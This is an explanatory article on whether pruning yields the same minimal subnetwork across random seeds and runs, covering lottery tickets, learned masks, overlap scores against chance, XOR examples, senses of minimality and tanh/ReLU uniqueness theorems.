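# Non-uniqueness of minimal pruned networks across random seeds and pruning runs

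## What does pruning leave behind, and when are two pruned networks the same?

Pruning means removing parts of a neural network while trying to preserve its performance. A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word. Most networks have far more weights than their task needs. Frankle and Carbin (2018) report in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that pruning can usually remove more than 90 per cent of the weights without reducing accuracy. Engineers prune to save memory, energy and computing time.

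Some researchers prune for a different reason, to find out how a network works. A large language model has millions of internal connections, too many for anyone to read. If a procedure deletes all but a thousand and the model still does a task about as well as before, the remaining thousand look like a good place to search for how it does that task. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) pruned CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion weights. They kept 1,041 of the 3,872,820 connections between its components, and the pruned model still evaluated Boolean expressions (strings of *True*, *False*, *and*, *or* and *not*) with 79.25 per cent accuracy, against 82 per cent for the whole model. Researchers call what remains a circuit. *NeuroSurgeon* (2023), which presents a software toolkit for this kind of work, says only that the surviving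 parts *might* implement some high-level computation.

Training and pruning both involve random choices, so a second run might leave a different thousand connections. Anyone who calls the remainder "the" mechanism assumes that it would leave the same ones. Experiments can settle whether it does, provided that everyone agrees on what "the same" means. The definition isn't obvious, since one natural score for sameness gives 82 per cent to two unrelated selections.

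### A network with six weights

Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not. The output is a weighted sum of the two hidden units' values, so the network has six weights in total. The inputs are zero or greater, and the network answers "yes" whenever its output is above zero. Training it on the question "is *a* larger than *b*?" might produce the weights in this table.

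| Connection | Trained weight | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* → unit 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *b* → unit 1 | −1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* → unit 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *b* → unit 2 | −0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| unit 1 → output | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| unit 2 → output | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A mask is a list with a one for every part to keep and a zero for every part to remove. Multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask gives the pruned network. Mask A keeps three weights of six, so its density is 0.5, and so is its sparsity, which is one minus density. (Frankle and Carbin use "sparsity" for the share kept, which trips up many readers of their paper.)

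Under mask A, the network computes *a* − *b* in unit 1 and answers every question correctly. Under mask B, it does the same in unit 2. The two masks have no weights in common, and removing any remaining weight from either would cause wrong answers, so each is minimal in at least one sense. Mask C keeps fewer weights but gives some wrong answers, because it outputs "yes" whenever *a* is above zero. The pair (1, 3) would reveal this mistake, but a test set containing only (2, 1) and (0, 1) would not.

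In practice, masks vary in the size of the parts they remove. Paganini and Forde (2020), in *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets*, distinguish unstructured pruning, which removes single connections, from structured pruning, which removes whole units or channels. They also distinguish local pruning, which takes a fixed share from every layer, from global pruning, which ranks the parts of all layers together. Work on language models often masks larger components. These models are usually transformers, which consist of attention heads that carry information between word positions and MLP blocks that process it at each position. Bhaskar and colleagues mask the edges between these components, where an edge means that one component reads another's output.

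### Iterative magnitude pruning

Magnitude pruning removes the weights nearest to zero. In the six-weight network, removing the three smallest in magnitude (0.8, 0.9 and −0.9) gives mask A. If training had left slightly larger weights around unit 2, the same rule would have given mask B.

Frankle and Carbin used pruning to find sparse networks that train well from scratch. Pruned networks work well after training, but people who tried to train such sparse networks from scratch usually got lower accuracy. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense network with random starting weights contains a sparse subnetwork that, trained alone from those same starting weights, matches the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. Formally, suppose the full network with starting weights $\theta_0$ reaches its lowest validation loss at step $j$ with test accuracy $a$. The hypothesis is that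 there is a mask $m$, with far fewer ones than the network has weights, for which the network starting from $m \odot \theta_0$ (each weight times its mask entry) reaches its lowest validation loss at step $j' \le j$ with test accuracy $a' \ge a$. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket. The hypothesis requires only that at least one winning ticket exists, so a network could have many.

To find one, Frankle and Carbin run this cycle, now known as iterative magnitude pruning:

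1. Draw random starting weights and set every mask entry to one.
2. Train the network.
3. Among the weights still present, remove the smallest, typically a fifth of them.
4. Reset the survivors to their starting values.
5. Go back to step 2, until the mask is as sparse as desired.

If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, density after *n* rounds is 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.51 after three rounds, 0.21 after seven and 0.11 after ten. The method takes a lot of computation, and Frankle and Carbin had to train a network 15 or more times in a row for a single result.

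On LeNet, a small network of 266,000 weights for recognising handwritten digits, the tickets learned fastest at a density of about 21 per cent, reaching the stopping point 38 per cent earlier than the full network. At 3.6 per cent, their performance had returned to that of the full network. Frankle and Carbin also gave each mask fresh random weights. These networks fell below the original accuracy at a density of 21.1 per cent, whereas the real tickets did so only at 2.9 per cent. A winning ticket therefore needs both its mask and its particular starting weights, at least at high sparsity. The starting weights matter less when fewer weights are pruned. Frankle and Carbin confirm an earlier finding that VGG-19, a larger image network, can lose up to 80 per cent of its weights, be retrained from new random weights and still match the full network.

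Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that, on larger networks at their standard settings, the original recipe produced subnetworks that did no better than randomly pruned ones. They fixed this by resetting the surviving weights to their values after a short stretch of training, instead of their initial values. For ResNet-20, an image network with 274,000 weights, 500 steps were enough, which is less than one per cent of the training. Because such a subnetwork no longer starts from random weights, they call it "matching" and reserve "winning ticket" for subnetworks reset to their initial values. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) builds on the same cycle and describes a variant without the reset.

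The pruning mask is made by ranking the weights and removing those below a cutoff. Paganini and Forde point out that the ranking is noisy because training is random, large networks leave many weights poorly determined, and some weights have not settled when training stops. A weight near the cutoff can therefore be either kept or pruned.

### Masks learned on a frozen network

The other procedure keeps the trained weights fixed and trains only the mask. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) applied it to the language model BERT to find subnetworks that suffice for tasks such as labelling parts of speech. The aim was to show what the model already captures without teaching it anything new.

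Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves numbers by small steps and so needs quantities that vary smoothly. A list of zeros and ones does not. The common way round this comes from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (2017). Each frozen weight $\phi_i$ gets a trainable number $\theta_i$, and at every step the program draws a random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1 and computes a soft mask entry $Z_i$:

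$$S_i = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\tfrac{U_i}{1-U_i} + \theta_i\right)\right), \qquad Z_i = \min(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,S_i - 0.1)).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the draws cluster near 0 and 1. $S_i$ never reaches exactly 0 or 1, but stretching it to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clipping the result to between 0 and 1 makes exact zeros and ones common. The network then runs with weights $\phi_i Z_i$. Gradient descent adjusts the $\theta_i$ to lower the error on the task plus a penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the average probability that a mask entry is not zero. A larger $\lambda$ therefore pushes more entries toward zero. When training ends, a threshold turns each entry into 0 or 1. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same method.

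Mask-training methods differ in their details, some of which affect repeatability. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, force mask entries to 0 or 1 during training, because a fractional entry could rescale a weight and so change what the network computes. They start every entry with a 0.9 probability of being kept. *Break It Down* (2023) uses continuous sparsification, which gradually hardens a soft mask without random draws, removing one source of variation between runs.

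Pruning methods also differ in what they put in place of a removed part. Cao and colleagues use zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) changed their method so that a masked component delivers the activity it would have had on a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with a different name in it. Bhaskar and colleagues do the same for edges. A mask entry of zero can therefore mean either that the part outputs zero or that it carries information from the corrupted input.

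Cao and colleagues tested whether a learned mask uncovers something already in the network or builds something new. They learned masks, along with a small classifier on top, on models with randomly reset weights. For dependency parsing (finding which word depends on which), the score was 86.86 on the pre-trained model and 54.31 with the main body of the network reset, so most of what the mask found was already in the pre-trained model. For parts of speech, the scores were 93.39 and 87.53, which is much weaker evidence, though the reset model still had its trained word representations, and many words have only one likely part of speech. Csordás and colleagues instead masked about half the layers of a trained network, left the rest whole, and looked for a mismatch between the halves. Accuracy dropped only a little in almost every configuration. The exception was a large, heavily oversized network,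 and they speculate that it had combined several alternative pathways, which the half-mask cut in two.

Iterative magnitude pruning finds connections that could have been trained without the rest of the network, whereas learning a mask finds parts of an already trained network that suffice for some task.

### What a seed changes

A computer generates "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting number, called the seed, so a program given the same seed makes the same random choices. During training, these choices include the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and data augmentation, which is the random cropping or flipping of images. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also lists dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, and the split of the data into training and test sets. Learning a mask involves further random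 choices: the starting mask values (if the program draws them at random), the draw of $U_i$ at every step, and the order of the examples used to train the mask.

Unlike the other sources of randomness, hardware noise can't be controlled with a seed. It arises because graphics processors add up numbers in an order that can vary from run to run, which changes the rounding. A researcher can only switch it on or off, and switching it off slows the computation. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) measured a difference of 0.003 per cent in the output of one operation, but such small differences grow during training. In the experiments of *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on ordinary processors were identical once every random choice was fixed, while on graphics processors the weights of two such runs diverged within 100 steps.

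With long enough training, varying only one source of randomness produces about as much variation as varying all of them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points when everything varied and 0.158 when only the starting weights did. When training lasted 4 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 64, the same restriction reduced the standard deviation noticeably, from 0.45 to 0.38. These figures measure accuracy, not masks, but they suggest that varying only the data order restricts the outcome less than one might expect.

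What a repeat can show depends on how much of the process the researcher repeats.

| What the researcher repeats | What stays fixed | What can differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, from new starting weights | architecture, data, pruning method | starting weights, data order, augmentation, dropout, hardware noise |
| Training, from the same starting weights | the above and the starting weights | data order, augmentation, dropout, hardware noise |
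| Pruning only, on one trained network | every trained weight | starting mask values, mask draws, order of the data for the mask, hardware noise |

Each training run produces a different network, so masks from two training runs may differ and both be correct. If two pruning runs on the same trained network give different masks, either the network contains several sufficient subnetworks or the pruning procedure is unreliable.

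This distinction is less clear for iterative magnitude pruning, which retrains the network in every round, so running it twice from the same starting weights means two series of training runs. In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) drew five sets of starting weights, ran the whole cycle five times on each, and let the other random choices vary. By contrast, sorting the weights of one trained network by size gives the same mask every time. A second pruning run on the same trained network is therefore informative only where the pruning procedure itself makes random choices, as mask learning usually does.

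Paganini and Forde held the seed fixed, pruned with several methods, and got masks with little overlap but similar accuracy. This is evidence that different methods produce different masks, but it is little evidence of how repeatable any one method is.

### Four ways of being the same

The strictest way to compare two pruned networks is to check whether their masks have ones in the same positions. This is fair when both masks come from one trained network, because each position then refers to the same connection with the same weight. If the weights stay frozen, identical masks also produce identical behaviour. Lottery tickets with identical masks can behave differently because they still have to be trained. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 subnetworks with the same mask and starting weights but different data orders. Pairs of copies disagreed on about 1,100 of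 10,000 test images. When the starting weights came from slightly later in training, pairs disagreed on about 350.

A looser standard counts two networks as the same if they differ only in the order of their hidden units. In the small network, swapping the two hidden units along with their weights turns mask A into mask B. This is called permutation symmetry. The LeNet used by Frankle and Carbin has hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, which can be arranged in about 10⁷⁷² ways without changing the network's function. Nothing makes two networks with different starting weights use the same position for a given job. Comparing them position by position would find only chance overlap, even if their wiring were identical apart from the order, so researchers first look for the reordering that brings the two closest, a step called alignment. With shared starting weights, comparing by position keeps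 some meaning because unit 17, for example, begins as the same unit in both runs, though it takes experiments to find out how long it stays the same.

Two pruned networks can also be the same in their outputs, regardless of their wiring. Masks A and B give the same answer on every input, though their raw outputs differ by a constant factor (when *a* is larger, *a* − *b* under A and 0.72 times that under B). Masks A and C agree on a badly chosen test set but far from everywhere. Real networks have too many possible inputs to test them all, so a claim of equal outputs nearly always means equal outputs on some sample.

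Equal accuracy is a weaker test still, because two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different images. Counting disagreements is better, but as Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues explain, the maximum possible count falls as accuracy rises. Two networks with 11 per cent error can disagree on at most 2,200 of 10,000 images, so 1,100 disagreements is half the maximum. With 8.5 per cent error the maximum is 1,700, and 350 is about a fifth of it. Higher accuracy alone accounts for some of the drop from 1,100 to 350, but not most of it. Bhaskar and colleagues compare the probabilities that the circuit and the full model give to each possible next word, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions match. This detects differences that comparing only the top answers would miss.

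The last kind of sameness is sameness of algorithm, which most people who prune to understand a network are looking for. Suppose another network sends *a* through unit 1 and *b* through unit 2, subtracts only at the output, and replaces any negative result with zero. For inputs of zero or more, its raw output matches the one under mask A, *a* − *b* when *a* is larger and zero otherwise. A researcher content with the description "subtract and check the sign" will call the two algorithms the same, but one who wants to know where the network stores *b* will not, because only the new network has a unit that holds *b* alone. The answer depends on how detailed a description the researcher wants, so two researchers can disagree about it while agreeing on every measurement. Output tests can't settle it, however large they are. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that even if one of their circuits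 is perfectly faithful to the model's outputs, it can misrepresent the computation inside the full model.

So a result about one kind of sameness does not automatically apply to the others. Two networks whose masks don't overlap may run the same algorithm in different places, as A and B do, and two networks with equal outputs may compute them differently.

### Scores for overlap, and what chance gives

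Most published numbers concern masks. Three scores are common, and masks A and C show how much the scores can differ. A keeps three weights, and C keeps two of those three.

- The shared fraction is the number of parts that both masks keep, divided by the size of one mask. When the sizes differ, Csordás and colleagues divide by the smaller one. For A and C this gives 2/2, or 1.
- Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union or IoU, divides the same number by the parts that at least one mask keeps. Here it is 2/3. Some papers report one minus this value, the Jaccard distance.
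- Simple agreement is the share of positions where the two masks have the same entry, shared zeros included. Here it is 5/6.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated masks would score. If both masks keep a share *d* of the parts, chosen at random, a given part is in both masks with probability *d*², in at least one with probability 2*d* − *d*², and in neither with probability (1 − *d*)². The expected shared fraction is *d*²/*d*, or *d*. In all but very small networks, the expected Jaccard similarity is very nearly *d*²/(2*d* − *d*²), or *d*/(2 − *d*). Expected agreement is *d*² + (1 − *d*)².

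| Density *d* | Shared fraction | Jaccard similarity | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.98 |

If two masks each keep 100 of 1,000 connections, a density of 0.1, they will share about 10 by chance. With 10 shared, together they keep 190 different connections, and both remove the other 810. They therefore agree on 820 of 1,000 positions, but only because both masks are mostly zeros. Two masks that share no kept connections would still agree on 800. Agreement at this density can only range from 0.80 to 1, so a score of 0.82 is near the bottom.

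In CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues found the circuit of 1,041 edges and another of 1,464 edges for the same task with worked examples in the prompt. The two share 653 edges, which is 63 per cent of the smaller circuit and gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.35. Random circuits of these sizes would share 0.4 edges on average, so the overlap is about 1,660 times chance (Bhaskar and colleagues report over 1,700). Simple agreement between the two circuits is 99.97 per cent, compared with 99.94 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes.

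Unequal mask sizes are a particular problem for Jaccard similarity because they limit how high it can be. Csordás and colleagues trained one network to add and to multiply and learned a mask for each operation. The multiplication mask had 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, so even if it had included every addition weight, the Jaccard similarity would have been only 1/3.8, or about 0.26. A low value in this case partly reflects the difference in size.

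Grosse and Backes calculate the overlap expected by chance from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes how many marked items turn up in a random draw. It gives the spread as well as the average, and the spread matters in small layers. The last layer of their small network has 840 weights. At a density of 0.1, the shared fraction expected there by chance is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so an observed value of 0.15 would be unremarkable. In the layer before it, which has 10,080 weights, the standard deviation is under 0.01, so 0.15 would be clearly above chance. Their results need careful reading because they describe overlap as a percentage of mask size, yet put the chance level at about 10 per cent for masks of density 0.2 and about 5 per cent for density 0.1. Those figures are close to the Jaccard values in the table and half the chance values for the shared fraction.

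The formulas also assume that every part has an equal chance of surviving, and global pruning breaks that assumption because it thins large layers much more than small ones. In VGG-19, the first convolutional layer has 1,728 weights and the last has 2.35 million. Suppose a tenth of a network's weights sit in layers that keep 55 per cent and the rest in layers that keep 5 per cent, so that overall density is 0.10. Two masks drawn at random within those layers would share 33 per cent of their weights and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.19. The whole-network formula gives chance values of 10 per cent and 0.053, so a researcher who used it would report an overlap of more than three times chance, even though the two runs had only their layer densities in common. Grosse and Backes avoid this by calculating the chance value separately for each layer.

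## Can a task have more than one smallest network?

If a task has more than one smallest network, two pruning runs can both succeed and still return different masks. Exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1, is small enough to check this by hand.

### Two networks for XOR

The networks in this example have the same form as the six-weight network, whose hidden units turn negative sums into zero. The usual name for such a unit is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It may also have a bias, a constant added to its sum. Here are two such networks:

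$$A = \mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

$$B = \mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2-x_1)$$

B is a known way to build an XOR gate from ReLU units, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the same formula. The table shows each hidden unit's value before the output weights are applied, and each network's output.

| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | A, output | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | B, output |
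| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks get all four XOR inputs right, but by different steps. A counts the ones and subtracts 2 if there are two. B has one unit for "$x_1$ without $x_2$" and another for "$x_2$ without $x_1$", and adds their outputs. Someone looking for a unit that detects two ones would find it only in A.

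Each network has six connections, four into the hidden units and two out of them, and five are never enough. A hidden unit that receives both inputs uses three connections, including the one to the output, and a unit that receives only one input uses two. A network with five connections can therefore have at most two hidden units, and only one of them can receive both inputs.

- Suppose no unit reads both inputs. The output is then a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, so the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have the same total as the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). For XOR, these totals are 0 and 2.
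- Suppose one unit reads both inputs and the other reads only $x_1$. When $x_2$ changes from 0 to 1, the output has to rise if $x_1$ is 0 and fall if $x_1$ is 1. Only the unit that reads $x_2$ can respond. As $x_2$ grows, a ReLU unit either never falls or never rises, depending on the sign of its weight on $x_2$, and $x_1$ can't change that. If the other unit reads $x_2$ instead, the same argument works with the inputs swapped.

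Both arguments still hold if the network only has to output more than ½ for "yes" and at most ½ for "no".

So A and B are both smallest networks for XOR, if size means the number of connections. The same connections survive in both, but they compute different functions. On the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, they agree along all four edges, so a test that varies one input while holding the other at 0 or 1 would find no difference. They differ everywhere inside the square, most of all at the centre, where A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

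Counting biases breaks the tie. A has one (the −1 in its second unit), so it needs seven numbers, while B needs six. Pruning that penalises biases would therefore favour B, while pruning that leaves them free would favour neither. Which mechanism is smallest depends on how size is measured, and nothing about XOR makes one measure better than the other.

If the hidden layer has four units, Network A can occupy any of the six pairs of units, so this one mechanism has six possible masks. As in the six-weight network, some of these masks have no connection in common. Different mechanisms can also have identical masks, as when one training run puts A in units 1 and 2 and another puts B there. Equal masks are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equal mechanisms, unless both masks apply to the same trained weights.

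A single trained network can also contain both mechanisms. For example, it could compute A in units 1 and 2 and B in units 3 and 4, output A + B, and count anything above ½ as "yes". On the four XOR inputs, the outputs are 0, 2, 2 and 0. Either half works without the other. No other mask with six connections works, because a working mask of that size has to keep two whole units, and the four pairs that take one unit from each half all get at least one input wrong. Two pruning runs on this network could therefore return masks that don't overlap and use different mechanisms. If training had put A in both halves, two runs could return the same two masks, still with zero overlap, but the second half would be a copy of the first.

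Which half matches the whole network depends on which extra input the researcher tries, so testing more inputs doesn't settle which half is "the" mechanism. At (0.5, 0.5), the whole network outputs 1, which means "yes". A also gives "yes", but B gives "no". At (0, 10), the whole network outputs 2, which also means "yes", but now B gives "yes" (its output is 10) and A gives "no" (its output is −8).

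### Four meanings of "minimal"

"Nothing more can be removed" could mean that no single part can be removed, or that no group of parts can. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses of minimality. All four require a test of whether a circuit is faithful, so whether a circuit is minimal can depend on the test used.

They illustrate the senses with a circuit that outputs the XOR of six components, $v_1$ to $v_6$. Component $v_1$ gives $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ both give $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ both give the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $v_6$ always gives 0. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so the full circuit outputs $x_2$. A selection of components is faithful if it also outputs $x_2$ for all four inputs. Of the 64 possible selections, 16 are faithful.

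| Sense | What it requires of a faithful selection | How many qualify | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks it | 16 | $v_1, v_6$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 8 | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | 5 | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful selection has fewer components | 1 | $v_1$ |

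The selection $v_1, v_2, v_3$ shows why groups matter. Removing $v_2$ alone leaves the $x_1$ from $v_3$ with nothing to cancel it, so the output is wrong. Removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does no harm. The pair $v_2, v_4$ can't shrink at all, and it recovers $x_2$ by a different route, from $x_1$ and the XOR of the two inputs. (Hadad and colleagues use $v_1$ to $v_5$ as their quasi-minimal example. It is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five breaks it.)

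Only the cardinal sense of "smallest" (fewest connections) gives a single answer here, and it doesn't always do so. For example, two masks tie in the network that contains both A and B.

Pruning runs can produce the same result because of the search procedure as well as because of the network. A greedy pruner starts with the full network, tries removing the components one by one, and leaves out each one that isn't needed for correct answers. In the six-component circuit, it removes only $v_6$, whatever order it follows, because removing any other single component gives wrong answers. It always ends with five components, although one would be enough. The circuit has seven other locally minimal selections, all of them smaller, but a researcher who ran the pruner a hundred times in random order would get the same mask every time and could conclude that it was the only minimal one.

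Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass of greedy search always goes through a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. They also prove that repeating the passes until a pass removes nothing gives a locally minimal circuit, though the number of faithfulness tests can grow with the square of the number of components. Greedy search is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit only if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and then one pass is enough. The test in the six-component example is not monotonic, since $v_1$ is faithful by itself but $v_1, v_2$ is not.

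Hadad and colleagues also give a strict test that is monotonic. For every input in a region, the circuit must stay within a set tolerance of the full network, whatever values the removed parts could take on inputs from a region at least as large. They also require that any mixture of those values be possible. Monotonicity still doesn't make the result unique. In the six-weight network for "is *a* larger than *b*?", either hidden unit is enough and so are both together, so choosing between whole units is monotonic. But a greedy pruner will remove whichever unit it tries first and keep the other. Hadad and colleagues prune in a fixed order, from later layers to earlier ones. Two runs in the same order will agree, but that isn't evidence that another order would give the same circuit.

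No greedy search guarantees the fewest components. For monotonic tests, Hadad and colleagues calculate or bound this number using blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must keep at least one. The smallest selection that includes a component from every blocking set is a smallest circuit. If a search has found only some of the blocking sets, the smallest selection that covers those gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. On a small network for handwritten digits, some greedy circuits matched this bound, so they were cardinally minimal, but this doesn't show how many other circuits have the same size.

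Magnitude pruning doesn't guarantee a network that is minimal in any of the four senses, because it removes weights in batches by size and doesn't test each removal. Learned masks don't guarantee one either, because a penalty and a threshold determine where pruning stops.

### When the smallest network is unique

For one family of networks, the smallest version really is unique. Sussmann proved this in 1992 for networks with a single hidden layer of tanh units. The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. A network with $n$ such units computes

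$$u(x) = s + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \tanh(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ holds the incoming weights of unit $i$, $b_i$ is its bias, $a_i$ is its outgoing weight and $s$ is a constant. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, state three conditions:

1. No unit has incoming weights that are all zero, which would make it constant.
2. No unit has an outgoing weight of zero, which would make it useless.
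3. No two units have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones, which would make it possible to merge them.

A network that meets all three conditions is irreducible, which is equivalent to having the fewest hidden units that can compute its function. The theorem is that if two irreducible networks compute the same function, they have the same number of units, and reordering the units and flipping signs turns one network into the other. Flipping means reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, which leaves its contribution unchanged. A network with $n$ units has $2^n n!$ such versions, or 384 for four units, and they all do the same computation.

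The proof works because tanh units with different weights can't cancel each other out. If the two networks compute the same function, their difference is zero for every input. If a unit in one network had no counterpart in the other (the same unit or its sign-flipped version), its term would remain in this difference. But a sum of distinct tanh units and a constant is zero everywhere only if every unit's coefficient is zero. Bioli and colleagues point out that the networks only need to agree on some open region of inputs, however small, because the behaviour of tanh there determines it everywhere else.

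Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, turns the theorem into a step-by-step test that also works for networks with redundant units. The test deletes or merges the redundant units, flips signs until the incoming weights are positive, and sorts the units. Two networks compute the same function if and only if these steps produce the same list of numbers for both.

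Similar theorems hold for deeper tanh networks. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* proves uniqueness under conditions that almost all networks meet, but one condition is that every weight is nonzero, which excludes pruned networks. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) later settled the question of uniqueness for feed-forward tanh networks in general, including those whose units don't form regular layers.

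### Why the theorem doesn't protect a pruned network

Sussmann's theorem compares networks that give the same output across a whole region of inputs, but researchers who prune networks test them on a finite set of inputs. A network with two tanh units for XOR has nine adjustable numbers (four incoming weights, two biases, two outgoing weights and the constant), and the task imposes only four requirements. Both A and B have tanh versions. With suitable outgoing weights and constant, the units $\tanh(k(x_1+x_2-\tfrac12))$ and $\tanh(k(x_1+x_2-\tfrac32))$ give exactly 0, 1, 1, 0 for any positive $k$. So do $\tanh(k(x_1-x_2-\tfrac12))$ and $\tanh(k(x_2-x_1-\tfrac12))$. All these networks are irreducible, and one tanh unit can't compute XOR, so the task has infinitely many smallest networks. By the theorem, they compute different functions, even though they agree on all four XOR inputs.

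Hadad and colleagues searched four image networks for circuits that matched the full network on sampled images, then checked whether each match held for every slight change to those images. The match held for between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of the circuits, depending on the network. Requiring this stronger match during the search produced larger circuits. On handwritten digits, the average size rose from 12.6 to 15.8 units, so the sampled test had been accepting circuits too small to pass the stricter one.

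Pruning also allows some loss, and networks with nearly equal outputs can have very different weights. Bioli and colleagues note that weights can grow without limit while the outputs converge. They prove that this can't happen when the outputs converge to those of an irreducible network with the same number of units. If the outputs are close enough to that network's, the weights must also be similar, up to reordering and sign flips. But the result gives no threshold for "close enough", so it doesn't establish whether a one per cent drop in accuracy is small enough. It also doesn't cover networks with more units.

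The theorem counts units, whereas most pruning counts connections. If the outputs must match exactly, the same network is smallest by either count, because deleting or merging redundant units never adds connections. But pruning can only delete, not merge, so it may not reach that network. For example, the network $\tfrac12\tanh(x) + \tfrac12\tanh(x)$ has four connections, and deleting one or more of them changes the output. Pruning therefore can't make it smaller, although a single unit with two connections can compute $\tanh(x)$. The same is true for outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.7, or any other two nonzero numbers that add up to one.

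Networks with redundant hidden units come in continuous families. Farrugia-Roberts proves that any two of them with the same function and the same number of hidden units are joined by a path of networks that all compute that function. If half the units would be enough to compute it, the path needs at most seven straight segments. Exact redundancy almost never occurs in randomly chosen weights, but Farrugia-Roberts argues that trained weights are not random and that training might favour redundant networks.

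### What changes with ReLU units

Most of the pruned networks discussed so far use ReLU units. Flipping signs doesn't preserve their output, because $\mathrm{relu}(-z)$ is not $-\mathrm{relu}(z)$. Rescaling does. For example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so every ReLU network has infinitely many equivalent versions, even with its units in a fixed order. Rescaling keeps zero weights at zero but changes the magnitudes of others, so it can change which weights magnitude pruning removes.

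Farrugia-Roberts lists three results for ReLU networks that resemble Sussmann's, by Phuong and Lampert (2020), Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2021), and Stock and Gribonval (2022). All of them leave out certain exceptional sets of weights. The following identity shows what an exception can look like:

$$\mathrm{relu}(x_1)+\mathrm{relu}(x_2)+\mathrm{relu}(-x_1-x_2) = \mathrm{relu}(-x_1)+\mathrm{relu}(-x_2)+\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)$$

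The identity holds because $\mathrm{relu}(z) = z + \mathrm{relu}(-z)$, and the inputs to the three ReLUs on the left, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_1-x_2$, add up to zero. Each ReLU unit puts one straight crease into the output, and this function has three creases, so it needs at least three units. Both sides have three units and seven connections and give the same output for every input, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. So for ReLU networks, more than one smallest network can match a function perfectly, even on unlimited data. Such exceptions require weights that cancel exactly, which randomly chosen weights almost never do.

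A more common problem is that two ReLU networks can agree in one region of inputs and differ elsewhere. For inputs of zero or more, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2+5)-5$ are equal, but when $x_1+x_2$ is −1, they are 0 and −1. With tanh units, two networks that agree in one region agree everywhere. Similar outputs also force similar weights near an irreducible tanh network, but Bioli and colleagues report that this does not hold in general for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

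### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

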